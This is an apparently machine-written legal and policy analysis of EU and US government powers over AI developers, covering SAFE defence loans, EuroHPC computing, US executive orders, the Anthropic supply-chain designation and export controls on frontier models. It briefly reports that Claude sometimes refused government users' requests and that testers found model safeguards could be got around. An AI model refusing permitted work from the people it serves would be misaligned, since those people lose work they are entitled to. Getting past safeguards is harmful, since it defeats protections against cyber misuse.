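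Leson's stronger argument is that the Council did not need to exclude Parliament, which had already shown that it could legislate quickly on defence. The ammunition programme took 78 days from proposal to adoption, and SAFE took 69 under the emergency procedure, only nine days fewer. However, the ammunition programme was the best case. The joint-purchasing programme took 15 months and the defence-industry programme took 21, and the Council could not know in advance how quickly Parliament would act.

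SAFE also has no test of financial need, which weakens the Council's appeal to solidarity as a justification. The three largest borrowers together can take up to 60% of the money, and Leson expects France to benefit substantially. In the Council's favour, the loans mainly attract governments that would pay more to borrow on their own. Germany, which can borrow cheaply, did not apply.

#### The likely result

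Chieze (2026) predicts in *The European Parliament's Challenge to SAFE* that Parliament will lose the case. The paper, published by Finabel, an organisation of European land forces, argues that the Court intervenes in emergency measures only if the institutions have made a manifest error. It also argues that Article 122 is not a last resort, so the Council could use it even though Article 173 was available.

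The outcome of Parliament's challenge to SAFE seems uncertain. The Court would probably defer to the Council on whether there was an emergency in 2025, because that is largely a political judgement. Whether SAFE is mainly financial assistance or industrial policy is a legal question, which the Court normally decides for itself. Parliament has a real chance of winning on this point, although loans are so central to SAFE that the Court may well classify it as assistance.

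SAFE also exempts the purchases it finances from value-added tax, although changes to EU tax rules normally require unanimity among member states. In statements to the Council of the EU, Hungary said that Article 122 could not be the sole basis for changing those rules, and Luxembourg expressed similar concerns. Parliament did not raise tax in its two pleas, but the exemption shows that the emergency power can remove a government's veto as well as Parliament's vote.

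The case was still pending in May 2026, and there seems to have been no Advocate General's opinion or judgment by early December.

Parliament asked the Court to keep SAFE's effects in place if SAFE is annulled, since governments have already signed loan agreements. Andrius Kubilius, the defence commissioner, said annulment "would not automatically suspend its implementation" (Bonini 2026, *Kubilius*). That depends on the judges granting Parliament's request, because an annulled act is normally void. If they do, SAFE would continue until Parliament and the Council replaced it with an ordinary law.

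The judgment may therefore matter most for later uses of Article 122. In *Legal certainty of the Security Action for Europe instrument*, Gomart, Bellamy and colleagues (2025) asked the Commission whether it would use the article again for other parts of its rearmament plan. A broad ruling for the Council could also help it act on AI. For instance, if Europe suddenly lost access to foreign AI chips, the Council could try to treat this as a supply emergency and finance computing centres without Parliament's vote, though no such proposal seems to exist.

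### Opening civilian programmes to defence

The EU funded military research through a separate programme, the Defence Fund. Horizon Europe, its main research programme, otherwise supported only civilian applications. In December 2025 the EU partly removed this separation by amending five regulations at once. The Council of the EU's *Outcome of the European Parliament's first reading* (2025) contains the text, which the Council and Parliament had negotiated beforehand.

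The amendments added defence to the Strategic Technologies for Europe Platform, which directs money from 11 EU programmes towards critical technologies. The platform previously covered digital technology, clean technology and biotechnology. The amendments also opened a Horizon Europe scheme for start-ups, the European Innovation Council Accelerator, to technologies with both civilian and military uses. A related scheme can now buy shares in companies that develop critical defence technologies. The exception to Horizon Europe's civilian-only rule applies only under the current EU budget, which ends in 2027.

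The preamble also gives a military purpose to AI gigafactories, the very large computing centres that the EU wants to help companies build. They "should become key infrastructure" for rapidly expanding the use of AI in defence technologies. A gigafactory's managers could cite this passage if someone objected that military work had no place in a publicly supported centre, although a preamble does not oblige them to reserve computing time for the army.

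The amending regulation cites ten treaty articles, none of which concerns defence. They cover industry, research, transport and energy networks, regional funding and the environment. It cites the environmental article because the law that created the technology platform also amended the EU's emissions trading rules. A law that amends several others often has to cite the articles behind each of them, so this mix is less suspicious than it may look.

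This time Parliament held a full vote and approved the text, voting down the Left group's proposal to reject the whole regulation. Most members who were unhappy with SAFE's legal basis evidently did not mind using economic powers for defence, as long as Parliament took part in the decision.

### Europe's public supercomputers

The EU buys supercomputers together with participating countries through the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC). EuroHPC's legal basis is Article 187 TFEU, a research power under which Parliament only gives an opinion. EuroHPC has about €7 billion for 2021 to 2027 from the EU, participating countries and companies.

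EuroHPC's largest machine, JUPITER in western Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips, which researchers and companies share. In 2024 the Council gave EuroHPC the additional task of running "AI factories", which offer computing and technical help to start-ups and researchers. In January 2026 it added AI gigafactories to EuroHPC's tasks. Each should have about 100,000 advanced AI chips, and the Commission wants to raise €20 billion for up to five of them, mostly from private investors.

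The EU can pay up to 17% of a gigafactory's investment in computing equipment, and the participating countries must pay at least as much. If the equipment costs €3 billion, the EU would pay at most €510 million. If the EU paid the full 17% and the countries matched it, private investors would cover about two-thirds of the cost. No gigafactory seems to be operating yet.

The Commission also announced a European Frontier AI Initiative in its October 2025 strategy on the use of AI. The initiative does not seem to have its own budget or law. It does not need a legal basis while it consists of meetings and plans, but it would need one to spend large sums or impose rules.

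The AI Office set up an Expert Forum on Frontier AI to inform the initiative. The forum, which includes developers, investors, researchers and officials, first met in April 2026. The European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings on EU competitiveness* (2026) summarises the views of more than 100 experts, which are not the Commission's official position.

The experts said Europe lacks computing infrastructure and growth capital on the scale frontier AI requires. They called computing and the energy to run it the most urgent priorities for the next two years. Since private investment drives frontier development worldwide, they wanted the EU to begin by making Europe more attractive to investors. Some also recommended public support for a few risky projects that could put Europe in the lead.

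The AI Office now plans to rank these recommendations and work with others to carry them out. This adds to the conflict of interest in its department. An American company facing a fine would point out that its supervisor was helping to plan European competitors.

### A larger and more flexible fund

The European Competitiveness Fund would make much more money available from 2028. The Commission proposed it in July 2025, mainly on the basis of Article 173. The Fund and Horizon Europe would together have more than €400 billion over seven years, about a fifth of the proposed EU budget. The Fund would finance AI as well as defence, space, health and clean technology. Parliament and the Council must both approve it, and apparently had not done so by early December 2026.

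The Fund would merge existing programmes and leave more decisions until after the legislators have voted. *Consolidating Commission Executive Power Through the European Competitiveness Fund?* finds that this would give the Commission more power under weak legal constraints. The Commission would decide many details through delegated acts, which Parliament or the Council can block, and through implementing acts, which a committee of national officials usually checks but Parliament cannot veto. Parliament's negotiators on the long-term budget feared that merging successful programmes into large funds would undermine those programmes.

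The Commission argues for flexibility on the grounds that nobody can plan seven years of spending in advance. The legislators designed the current budget before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and it could not absorb shocks as large as the war or the pandemic. When the money under a budget heading runs out, the Commission can draw on special reserves or propose a revision of the whole budget, but a revision needs the agreement of every government. A fund that could move money between technologies would be quicker. For example, a programme written in 2020 could hardly have set aside the right amount for large language models.

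Flexibility could even make the EU less dependent on emergency powers. If the ordinary budget could respond to a crisis, the Council would have a weaker case for using Article 122, and Parliament would at least have voted on the fund's rules. However, the European Papers article notes that the proposal's preamble repeatedly refers to crises and urgency, and raises the concern that methods the EU adopted for emergencies would become normal.

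Much depends on how precisely the final regulation defines what the Commission can fund. Parliament could accept a flexible fund but require a public explanation whenever the Commission moves a large sum, or insist that the biggest changes go through delegated acts. Parliament would then be able to block the most important decisions without slowing the Commission much.

### From money to control

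None of these programmes lets the EU order an AI developer to do anything. A developer is subject to their terms only if it applies for money or computing time, or sells to someone who has received EU money.

| Term | Who sets it |
|---|---|
| Eligibility for funding | Parliament and the Council in the regulation, then the Commission in work programmes |
| Foreign ownership | The same bodies, while national governments approve the guarantees of foreign-controlled companies |
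| Ownership and security terms for SAFE purchases | The Council in the regulation, while governments check their suppliers |
| Access to public supercomputers | EuroHPC's governing board for the EU's share of computing time |
| Access to the rest of a gigafactory | Mainly its private operators, within the terms of their public funding |

The Commission has the most influence where the law allows it to impose a condition but does not require it to. For instance, the December 2025 amendments allow work programmes to exclude foreign-controlled companies from support for technologies with civilian and military uses. The legislators created this option, but the Commission drafts the programmes and can therefore propose when to use it.

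Control could grow as developers come to depend on public computing. A start-up might train its first model on a EuroHPC machine and then need more time on it for the next version. If the governing board had since required developers to test large models for dangerous capabilities, the start-up would have to comply, pay for commercial computing or stop. The board would in effect have imposed a safety rule on the company without new AI safety legislation. EuroHPC does not seem to have such a rule, but the Defence Fund's condition on autonomous weapons shows that the EU can regulate conduct by attaching conditions to its support.

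The developers that need public computing are mostly start-ups, university groups and smaller firms. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their own computing or long-term contracts for it. Even Mistral, the best-known European developer, has been building a data centre near Paris. A developer with its own computing can refuse the EU's terms, so for now the terms have the least effect on the companies with the most capable models.

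This could change if gigafactories became large and cheap enough to attract frontier developers, but private investors would still provide most of the money. They would want paying customers, and strict public conditions might drive those customers to another data centre, so the EU would have to choose between strict terms and high demand.

The experts at the AI Office's forum identified other sources of leverage, including the size of the European market, the EU's regulatory strength and its lead in parts of the AI supply chain. The most obvious example is the Dutch company ASML, the only manufacturer of the machines needed to make the most advanced chips. But the Dutch government licenses exports of those machines, so the Commission cannot offer or withhold them on its own in negotiations with a developer.

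### Buying European AI

Public bodies can also support European developers by buying from them. The Commission's October 2025 strategy encouraged the public sector to "buy European" when it chooses AI, particularly open-source systems. The strategy does not bind public bodies, but the Commission has also worked on a law for cloud computing and AI and on a revision of the EU's purchasing rules, either of which could make a preference binding.

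A general preference for European suppliers would be harder to justify legally than SAFE's supplier rules. The EU's ordinary purchasing rules rest on single-market powers and exist mainly to stop public bodies from favouring local suppliers. The EU has also promised the United States and other countries access to many public contracts under a World Trade Organization agreement. Its security exceptions fit military purchases much better than routine administrative software.

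The main practical objection is that public bodies would get weaker systems. The forum's experts called models below the frontier "an imperfect substitute" for the best ones, and frontier development happens mostly outside the EU. A city that has to buy a less capable assistant may pay more for worse service, and its residents bear the cost of an industrial policy they did not choose.

How much this matters depends on the task. A model some way behind the frontier can probably summarise planning applications well enough, and keeping the data on European servers may be worth a small loss of quality. A weaker model is a much bigger problem for a government agency that defends computer networks, because attackers will not limit themselves to European models.

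Supporters can reply that buying only the best system available today could leave Europe permanently dependent on foreign suppliers. A developer without large customers cannot afford to catch up, and an American company could raise its prices or withdraw its service once European administrations rely on it. This is a good argument for dividing contracts among several suppliers and requiring software that can switch between models, but a weaker one for a fixed quota, which would guarantee European developers sales even if their models fell further behind.

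The EU would also have to define "European". A French company could sell a service that runs an American or Chinese open model on French servers, while a German developer could train its own model with money from American investors. A rule based on server location would favour the French company, and one based on ownership might exclude the German developer. Whoever wrote the definition would decide which developers could benefit from public purchasing, and the Commission would presumably write the first draft.

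## 2023 to May 2026: US control through old statutes, contracts and grants

On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden used the Defense Production Act to find out who was training large AI models. Congress had passed the act in September 1950, early in the Korean War, so that the armed forces could get steel, machine tools and other supplies ahead of civilian customers.

In Executive Order 14110, Biden told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were developing powerful models or planned to. Companies had to describe their training runs, their protections against model theft, and their safety test results. Until Commerce set its own threshold, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the figure in the EU's AI Act. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. Owners of very large computing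 clusters had to report those too.

The legal basis was section 705 of the Act, which lets the president demand reports from "any person" if they are "necessary or appropriate" to administer the Act. It expressly covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defence, and Commerce had long used it to survey sectors such as shipbuilding. The argument for extending it to AI was that the armed forces would come to depend on these models, so the government had to know what developers could build and how well they protected their models. Wilfully refusing to report is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison.

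Critics objected that section 705 exists to help the government use the Act's other powers, such as putting military orders first. Biden's order demanded safety results from companies even if they had no military contract, and it was meant to continue indefinitely. In September 2024 Commerce proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, which looks more like supervision than a survey. *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (Bullock, 2025) describes the attempt as controversial.

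The government probably had the better argument, because the section's wording is broad and a model that helps with cyberattacks or biological weapons matters to national defence. But section 705 only lets the government collect information, so Commerce could not have used it to stop a model's release, even if a report had revealed that the model was dangerous.

President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Commerce had not finished its rule, and no court seems to have ruled on the legal argument. The statute is still available to a later president who wants to try again.

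### Three limits from the Supreme Court

The Supreme Court has made it harder to use old statutes for new purposes. Under the major questions doctrine, which the Court applied by name in *West Virginia v. EPA* in 2022, an agency that claims a power of vast economic and political significance must point to clear authorisation from Congress. The Environmental Protection Agency had relied on a little-used section of the Clean Air Act to move electricity generation away from coal. The Court thought it unlikely that Congress had given the agency so much power through that section.

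A reporting duty for a handful of developers is probably too modest to count as a major question. A licence requirement for training large models would almost certainly count, since it would let an agency decide whether companies could make investments worth many billions of dollars. The government would then need a statute that clearly provides for such licences, and the Defense Production Act does not.

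The second limit is the Supreme Court's 2024 ruling in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. A judge reviewing an AI measure would now look for the statute's best reading, without giving extra weight to the agency's. However, the Court accepted that Congress can leave a choice to an agency, and gave "appropriate" as an example of a word that does so. Section 705 contains that word. A judge would still decide how far the section reaches, but Commerce would have considerable freedom within those bounds.

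The third came on 20 February 2026, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*. A 1977 law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, lets the president "regulate" imports after declaring an emergency linked to a foreign threat. Trump had used it to impose tariffs on most of the world. The Court held by six votes to three that the law's power to regulate imports does not include the power to tax them.

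For AI, the ruling means that declaring an emergency does not give the president powers beyond those in the statute. The 1977 law lets the president block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. An order forbidding American companies to rent computing to a foreign army would fit that description fairly well, but an order charging them a fee for each foreign customer would not. Only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine, while the other three found ordinary interpretation sufficient. How strictly the doctrine applies to foreign policy and security therefore remains unclear.

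### The government as a customer

These limits matter less when the government buys something, because a customer does not normally need a special statute to choose what to buy. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". A model must be truthful and accurate, and its developer must not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into its answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Contracts must require the supplier to pay for removing the model if the agency cancels because the supplier broke these rules.

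The order regulates only what agencies buy, so in theory a developer can sell the public a model with any opinions. But the developer may not want to train and maintain two versions, in which case the purchasing rule affects everyone who uses the model. Under the Constitution, the government can choose which speech it pays for but cannot use its money to control what a contractor says elsewhere. That distinction is hard to apply when a company sells essentially the same model to everyone.

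The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, went further on 9 January 2026, when Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed it to put "any lawful use" terms into all its AI contracts. Under those terms, the department could use a model for anything the law permits, even if the developer's own policy prohibited it.

### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, already did a lot of business with the armed forces, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Defense Department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed the department to use Claude for offensive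 cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to operate weapons without people, and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do with data on Americans. The department held that a supplier should not have a veto over lawful military operations.

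On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, the department would either label the company a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

The department never carried out the second threat, and it might not have worked. The Act lets the government make a company accept its orders and fill them before others. But under Commerce's regulations, a supplier may reject an order for something it does not supply, or from a customer who will not meet its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that it did not sell unrestricted Claude, and that the two prohibitions were among its regular terms. The government would have replied that it wanted the same software under a different contract.

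Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. On 3 March Hegseth signed the formal designations. The department relied on two procurement statutes that Congress had written mainly to counter sabotage and espionage. Lawfare, a website on national security law, found only one publicly reported earlier use of these powers.

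| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Enacted | 2011 | 2018 |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Who can use it | Mainly the defence secretary | Heads of federal agencies |
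| Which court hears a challenge | A federal district court | Only the appeals court for the D.C. Circuit |
| Result for Anthropic | Won on 27 August 2026 | Lost on 25 September 2026 |

Anthropic filed two suits on 9 March, one in San Francisco and one in Washington, because each statute has its own route to court.

#### The ruling for Anthropic

Judge Rita Lin in California blocked the government's measures provisionally in March and ruled against most of them in August. The government admitted that no statute allowed Hegseth to bar military contractors from all dealings with Anthropic. Lin also found the designation under § 3252 unlawful, because that statute concerns covert attacks by hostile parties, whereas Anthropic had openly insisted on a contract term.

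The department's evidence was thin. It relied on a four-page memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who was also negotiating the contract with Anthropic, although the department's own regulations required the risk assessment to come from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. Anthropic showed, without contradiction, that it cannot reach or alter a model once it is running on the department's systems. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might sabotage a later version. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

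Lin concluded that the government was violating the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had denied the company a fair hearing. The ruling does not require anyone to buy Claude, and the department can still end its contracts with Anthropic in the ordinary way.

#### The ruling for the department

The D.C. Circuit had been less sympathetic to Anthropic from the start. In April it refused to suspend the § 4713 designation while the case continued, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reported. The judges thought the financial harm to one company mattered less than the risk of courts managing the military's AI supply during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

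In September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority held that the department had ample support for treating Claude as a risk. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and Claude had sometimes refused requests from government users. A dispute over Claude's use in a military operation abroad had also left the department unsure whether it would work as needed.

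The majority read "manipulate" broadly, holding that a supplier can manipulate its product without a bad motive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the test as "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic's lack of access to running models did not change the result, because the department would need new versions and Anthropic would train those too. The majority also rejected the free speech claim, finding that the department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its views on AI regulation.

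Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" should have a similar meaning to the other verbs in the statute's list, such as "sabotage", which describe hostile or deceptive acts. On that reading, a company that openly enforces a restriction in its contract is not manipulating anything. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, adds that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own records point to different threats.

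The two rulings are formally compatible because the statutes differ. The majority's best argument is that Congress chose the wider phrase "any person" over "an adversary" in the later law. But that phrase only determines who can pose a risk. Henderson's reading of what that person must do seems better, because under the majority's reading the words "sabotage" and "maliciously" add very little.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, filed a brief supporting the department. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty an army faces if its supplier keeps control over lawful uses. There is a reasonable case for this worry, but an army can avoid the uncertainty by choosing another supplier. The designation also keeps Claude out of other contractors' work for the department.

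The majority's reading could apply to any frontier developer, because they all train their models to refuse some requests. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. The statute requires the secretary to find that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available", but the majority let Hegseth break completely with Anthropic without examining each contractor's use of Claude.

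On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to the rehearing because it had reversed three major rulings in the executive's favour since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Until the court decides, the department can keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Lin's judgment still protects Anthropic's other business with military contractors and civilian agencies.

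### Withholding money from the states

Congress has passed no general AI law, so states have written their own. Colorado has passed a law against discrimination by algorithms, and California requires frontier developers to publish safety plans. On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an executive order meant to get rid of state AI laws his administration considers too burdensome.

A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so the order told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state AI laws and told agencies to see whether they could withhold grants from states with such laws. It named one programme, the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment programme (BEAD). Congress created BEAD in 2021 with $42.45 billion to bring fast internet to places without it. Bullock puts the part not needed for building networks at more than $21 billion, and this is the money the order threatens.

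The Constitution's Spending Clause lets Congress attach conditions to federal money. The Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* lists three requirements for these conditions: Congress must authorise them, states must be able to understand them before choosing whether to accept the money, and they must relate to the programme's purpose.

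Congress gave Commerce a formula for dividing the BEAD broadband money among the states. Nothing in the statute seems to let Commerce withhold a state's share because of its AI laws. In June 2025 Congress considered tying broadband money to a pause on state AI regulation, but dropped the idea. That makes it harder to argue that Commerce already had this power.

**Clarity.** Commerce announced each state's allocation in June 2023, two and a half years before the order, so no state could have known then that an AI law might cost it the money. Commerce could write a clear condition into future agreements, but if the condition depended on a list of "onerous" laws that officials can extend at will, a legislature still couldn't tell whether its next bill would be added.

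**Relation to the programme.** According to the order, conflicting AI laws undermine BEAD because they hold back AI services, which need fast networks. Bullock finds this hard to take seriously, since a rule that makes AI companies publish safety plans hardly affects anyone laying cable. In 1987 the Supreme Court allowed Congress to withhold some highway money from states with a drinking age below 21, but drunk driving is obviously connected to road safety.

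States might also argue that the threat is coercive, as the Supreme Court ruled in 2012 about Congress's threat to withhold all of a state's Medicaid funding. That argument is weaker here because $21 billion spread over 56 states and territories averages $375 million each, a small part of most state budgets.

The states should win on these tests. In November 2025 a federal court in Rhode Island ruled for them in a similar case, over transport grants that required help with immigration enforcement. But BEAD's statute makes a lawsuit harder, because it exempts Commerce's decisions from the usual law on agency procedure and allows judges to overturn them only for corruption, fraud or misconduct. States would have to persuade a court that these rules do not protect a decision Commerce had no power to make.

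The threat can work even if it is unlawful, because a state may not want to wait years for its money. Poorer rural states need the broadband funds most, while California and New York can afford to keep their laws and go to court. The order may therefore deter the poorest states, whatever the merits of their laws.

### A task force looking for a law to enforce

The order also set up an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws. One of its main legal theories is the dormant commerce clause, a doctrine that judges derive from Congress's power over interstate trade. The doctrine bars states from discriminating against out-of-state businesses or excessively burdening interstate trade.

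The argument resembles the EU's case for the AI Act because both start from the cost of complying with many different rules. But Parliament and the Council could use the EU's single-market power to pass a law replacing national rules, whereas the task force has to persuade judges to strike down state laws without a federal law that overrides them. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork from cruelly confined pigs, even though it affected farmers nationwide. Most state AI laws treat local and outside companies alike, so the argument looks weak. The Harvard Law Review essay adds that online companies can now adapt their services to each state, which they could not easily do in the 1990s.

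Two other parts of the order rely on old statutes:

- The Federal Communications Commission must consider a national reporting standard for AI models that would override state rules. Its statute covers telecommunications, and an AI model is not a telecommunications service. Even Lawrence Spiwak, who wants federal rules to replace state ones, thinks the commission is very unlikely to succeed.
- The Federal Trade Commission must explain how its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require AI models to alter truthful answers. Colorado's law is an obvious target, but it prohibits only unlawful discrimination and does not appear to require false answers.

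Both would probably fail under *Loper Bright*, and a national reporting standard could raise a major question as well.

### Testing by agreement

The United States and Britain have also gained some influence over frontier models without claiming power to compel developers. Each government set up an AI Safety Institute around the time of the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June.

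CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency with general powers to do research and work with companies. The British institute is part of the government's technology department and has no statute of its own. Neither can make a developer hand over a model or delay its release.

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the American institute access to major new models before and after release. The two institutes then jointly tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. They examined whether the models could help with biological research, cyberattacks and software development. For Claude, they also examined how easily users could get around its safeguards.

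Developers agree to this partly because only governments have the secret information needed to test properly whether a model would help someone build a nuclear weapon. Test results can also reassure customers, and cooperation weakens the case for compulsory testing.

Other laws can make a voluntary promise partly binding. California fines large frontier developers that break their own published safety plans, so a company that promises outside testing in its plan has to carry it out. Trump's order may target state laws of this kind. A company that falsely advertised government testing could also face a federal case for deception.

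A developer can still decide how much access to give and when, and can end the arrangement if it dislikes the results. But it would have to consider the government's other powers over it, which by late 2026 included export controls on models and Executive Order 14409. Even before then, developers had seen from the designation of Anthropic how the government might treat a refusal.

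## June to December 2026: US export controls on models and review before release

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to let the federal government examine their most capable models before release. The order states that it does not authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. Ten days later the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use two of its models.

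Both measures grew out of concern about cyberattacks. In April, Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model that reportedly found weaknesses that human researchers had missed for decades in widely used software. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, Anthropic thought Mythos was too dangerous to release publicly and let only the US government and a few dozen companies test it.

### A voluntary review with classified criteria

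J. Benton Heath, a law professor, sets out the order's procedure in Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*:

1. A developer approaches the government about a model it is building.
2. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, assesses the model's cyber capabilities against classified benchmarks and decides whether it is a "covered frontier model".
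3. If it is, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days.
4. The developer then releases the model to "trusted partners", whom it selects together with the government.

The order does not define a trusted partner or say when everyone else may use the model. Heath points out that the 30-day review ends when trusted partners get access, not at public release as press reports described, so the public could wait much longer. The administration had planned a 90-day review but shortened it to gain the industry's support.

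The order cites no statute as authority for the review and needs none as long as developers can decline. To compel a developer, the government needed a different legal basis and chose export law.

### The letter of 12 June

About a week after the order, Anthropic released Fable 5, essentially Mythos with added safeguards for public use. Another US company then told senior officials that users could get around the safeguards meant to prevent its use in cyberattacks.

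On the evening of Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The Commerce Department uses such letters to notify an individual company that it needs a licence for named exports. The requirement takes effect at once, without public consultation. The department had previously used these letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

The US order required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, under threat of criminal and civil penalties (News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). It covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's employees, but not permanent residents. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer. It could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched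 off both models for everyone (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026).

Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the two sides disagree about what led to the letter. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw Fable, and Anthropic had refused. Anthropic said the tester had found only minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models shared.

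The government's best argument is that officials cannot spend months consulting the public on a regulation if a model on general sale can help a foreign intelligence service attack computer networks. Sacks says officials also tried persuasion first. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the concerns (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

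But the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. Defense Secretary Hegseth, whose department was still fighting Anthropic in court over the supply-chain designation, publicly celebrated the letter. Together, these facts make it harder to accept that the models' abilities were the only reason for the letter, though they don't prove that officials acted out of hostility.

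### Exemptions, then withdrawal

On 26 June Lutnick let certain "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 without a licence. The exemption also covered foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic. Anthropic described the partners as US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Lutnick also reserved the right to change the licence requirements again, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*.

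Commerce lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic said it would start restoring access the next day. Fable's users had been without access for about two and a half weeks.

The episode may have a more lasting effect on Anthropic's future releases. In the 26 June letter, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had committed to working with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models. He did not elaborate, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

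### OpenAI delays a launch

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. It showed the government the models' capabilities beforehand, and officials asked it to begin with a small group of partners. OpenAI agreed and gave the government the partners' names. Ruwitch and Simon (2026) reported in *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model* that the company let the administration screen users.

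Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told customers this was "bad news". The company called the limited release a "short-term step" while it worked with officials on a repeatable process for later models. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch.

The government does not seem to have cited any law for its request, and it needed none if OpenAI agreed freely. But OpenAI had just seen its main competitor lose its two best models within hours of receiving a letter.

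### Did export law allow the letter?

Lutnick's letter cited one provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and one of the Export Administration Regulations. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers those regulations, which control goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Even if both provisions applied, the government would also have to show that the models were controlled items and that using them remotely was an export.

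#### Section 4817(b)(1): emerging technology

This part of the 2018 act requires Commerce to control exports of emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. It allows interim controls, such as notifying a particular company, so an is-informed letter is a suitable way to impose them. A model that is unusually good at breaking into computers could well count as an emerging technology.

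However, the government is supposed to identify such technologies first, through a process that involves several agencies and public notice. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick on 18 June whether Commerce had done this (Members of Congress' *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)). Interim controls would still be useful in the period between identifying a technology and writing full regulations for it, though the government could argue that having to wait for public comments would make them pointless. If Commerce skipped the identification step, this section probably cannot support the letter by itself.

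#### Section 744.22(b): military intelligence

Under this regulation, BIS can require a licence for any item the export regulations cover if there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence in listed countries, such as China, Russia or Venezuela, will obtain or use it. The law firm Mayer Brown finds in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the models' reported abilities give this concern a factual basis.

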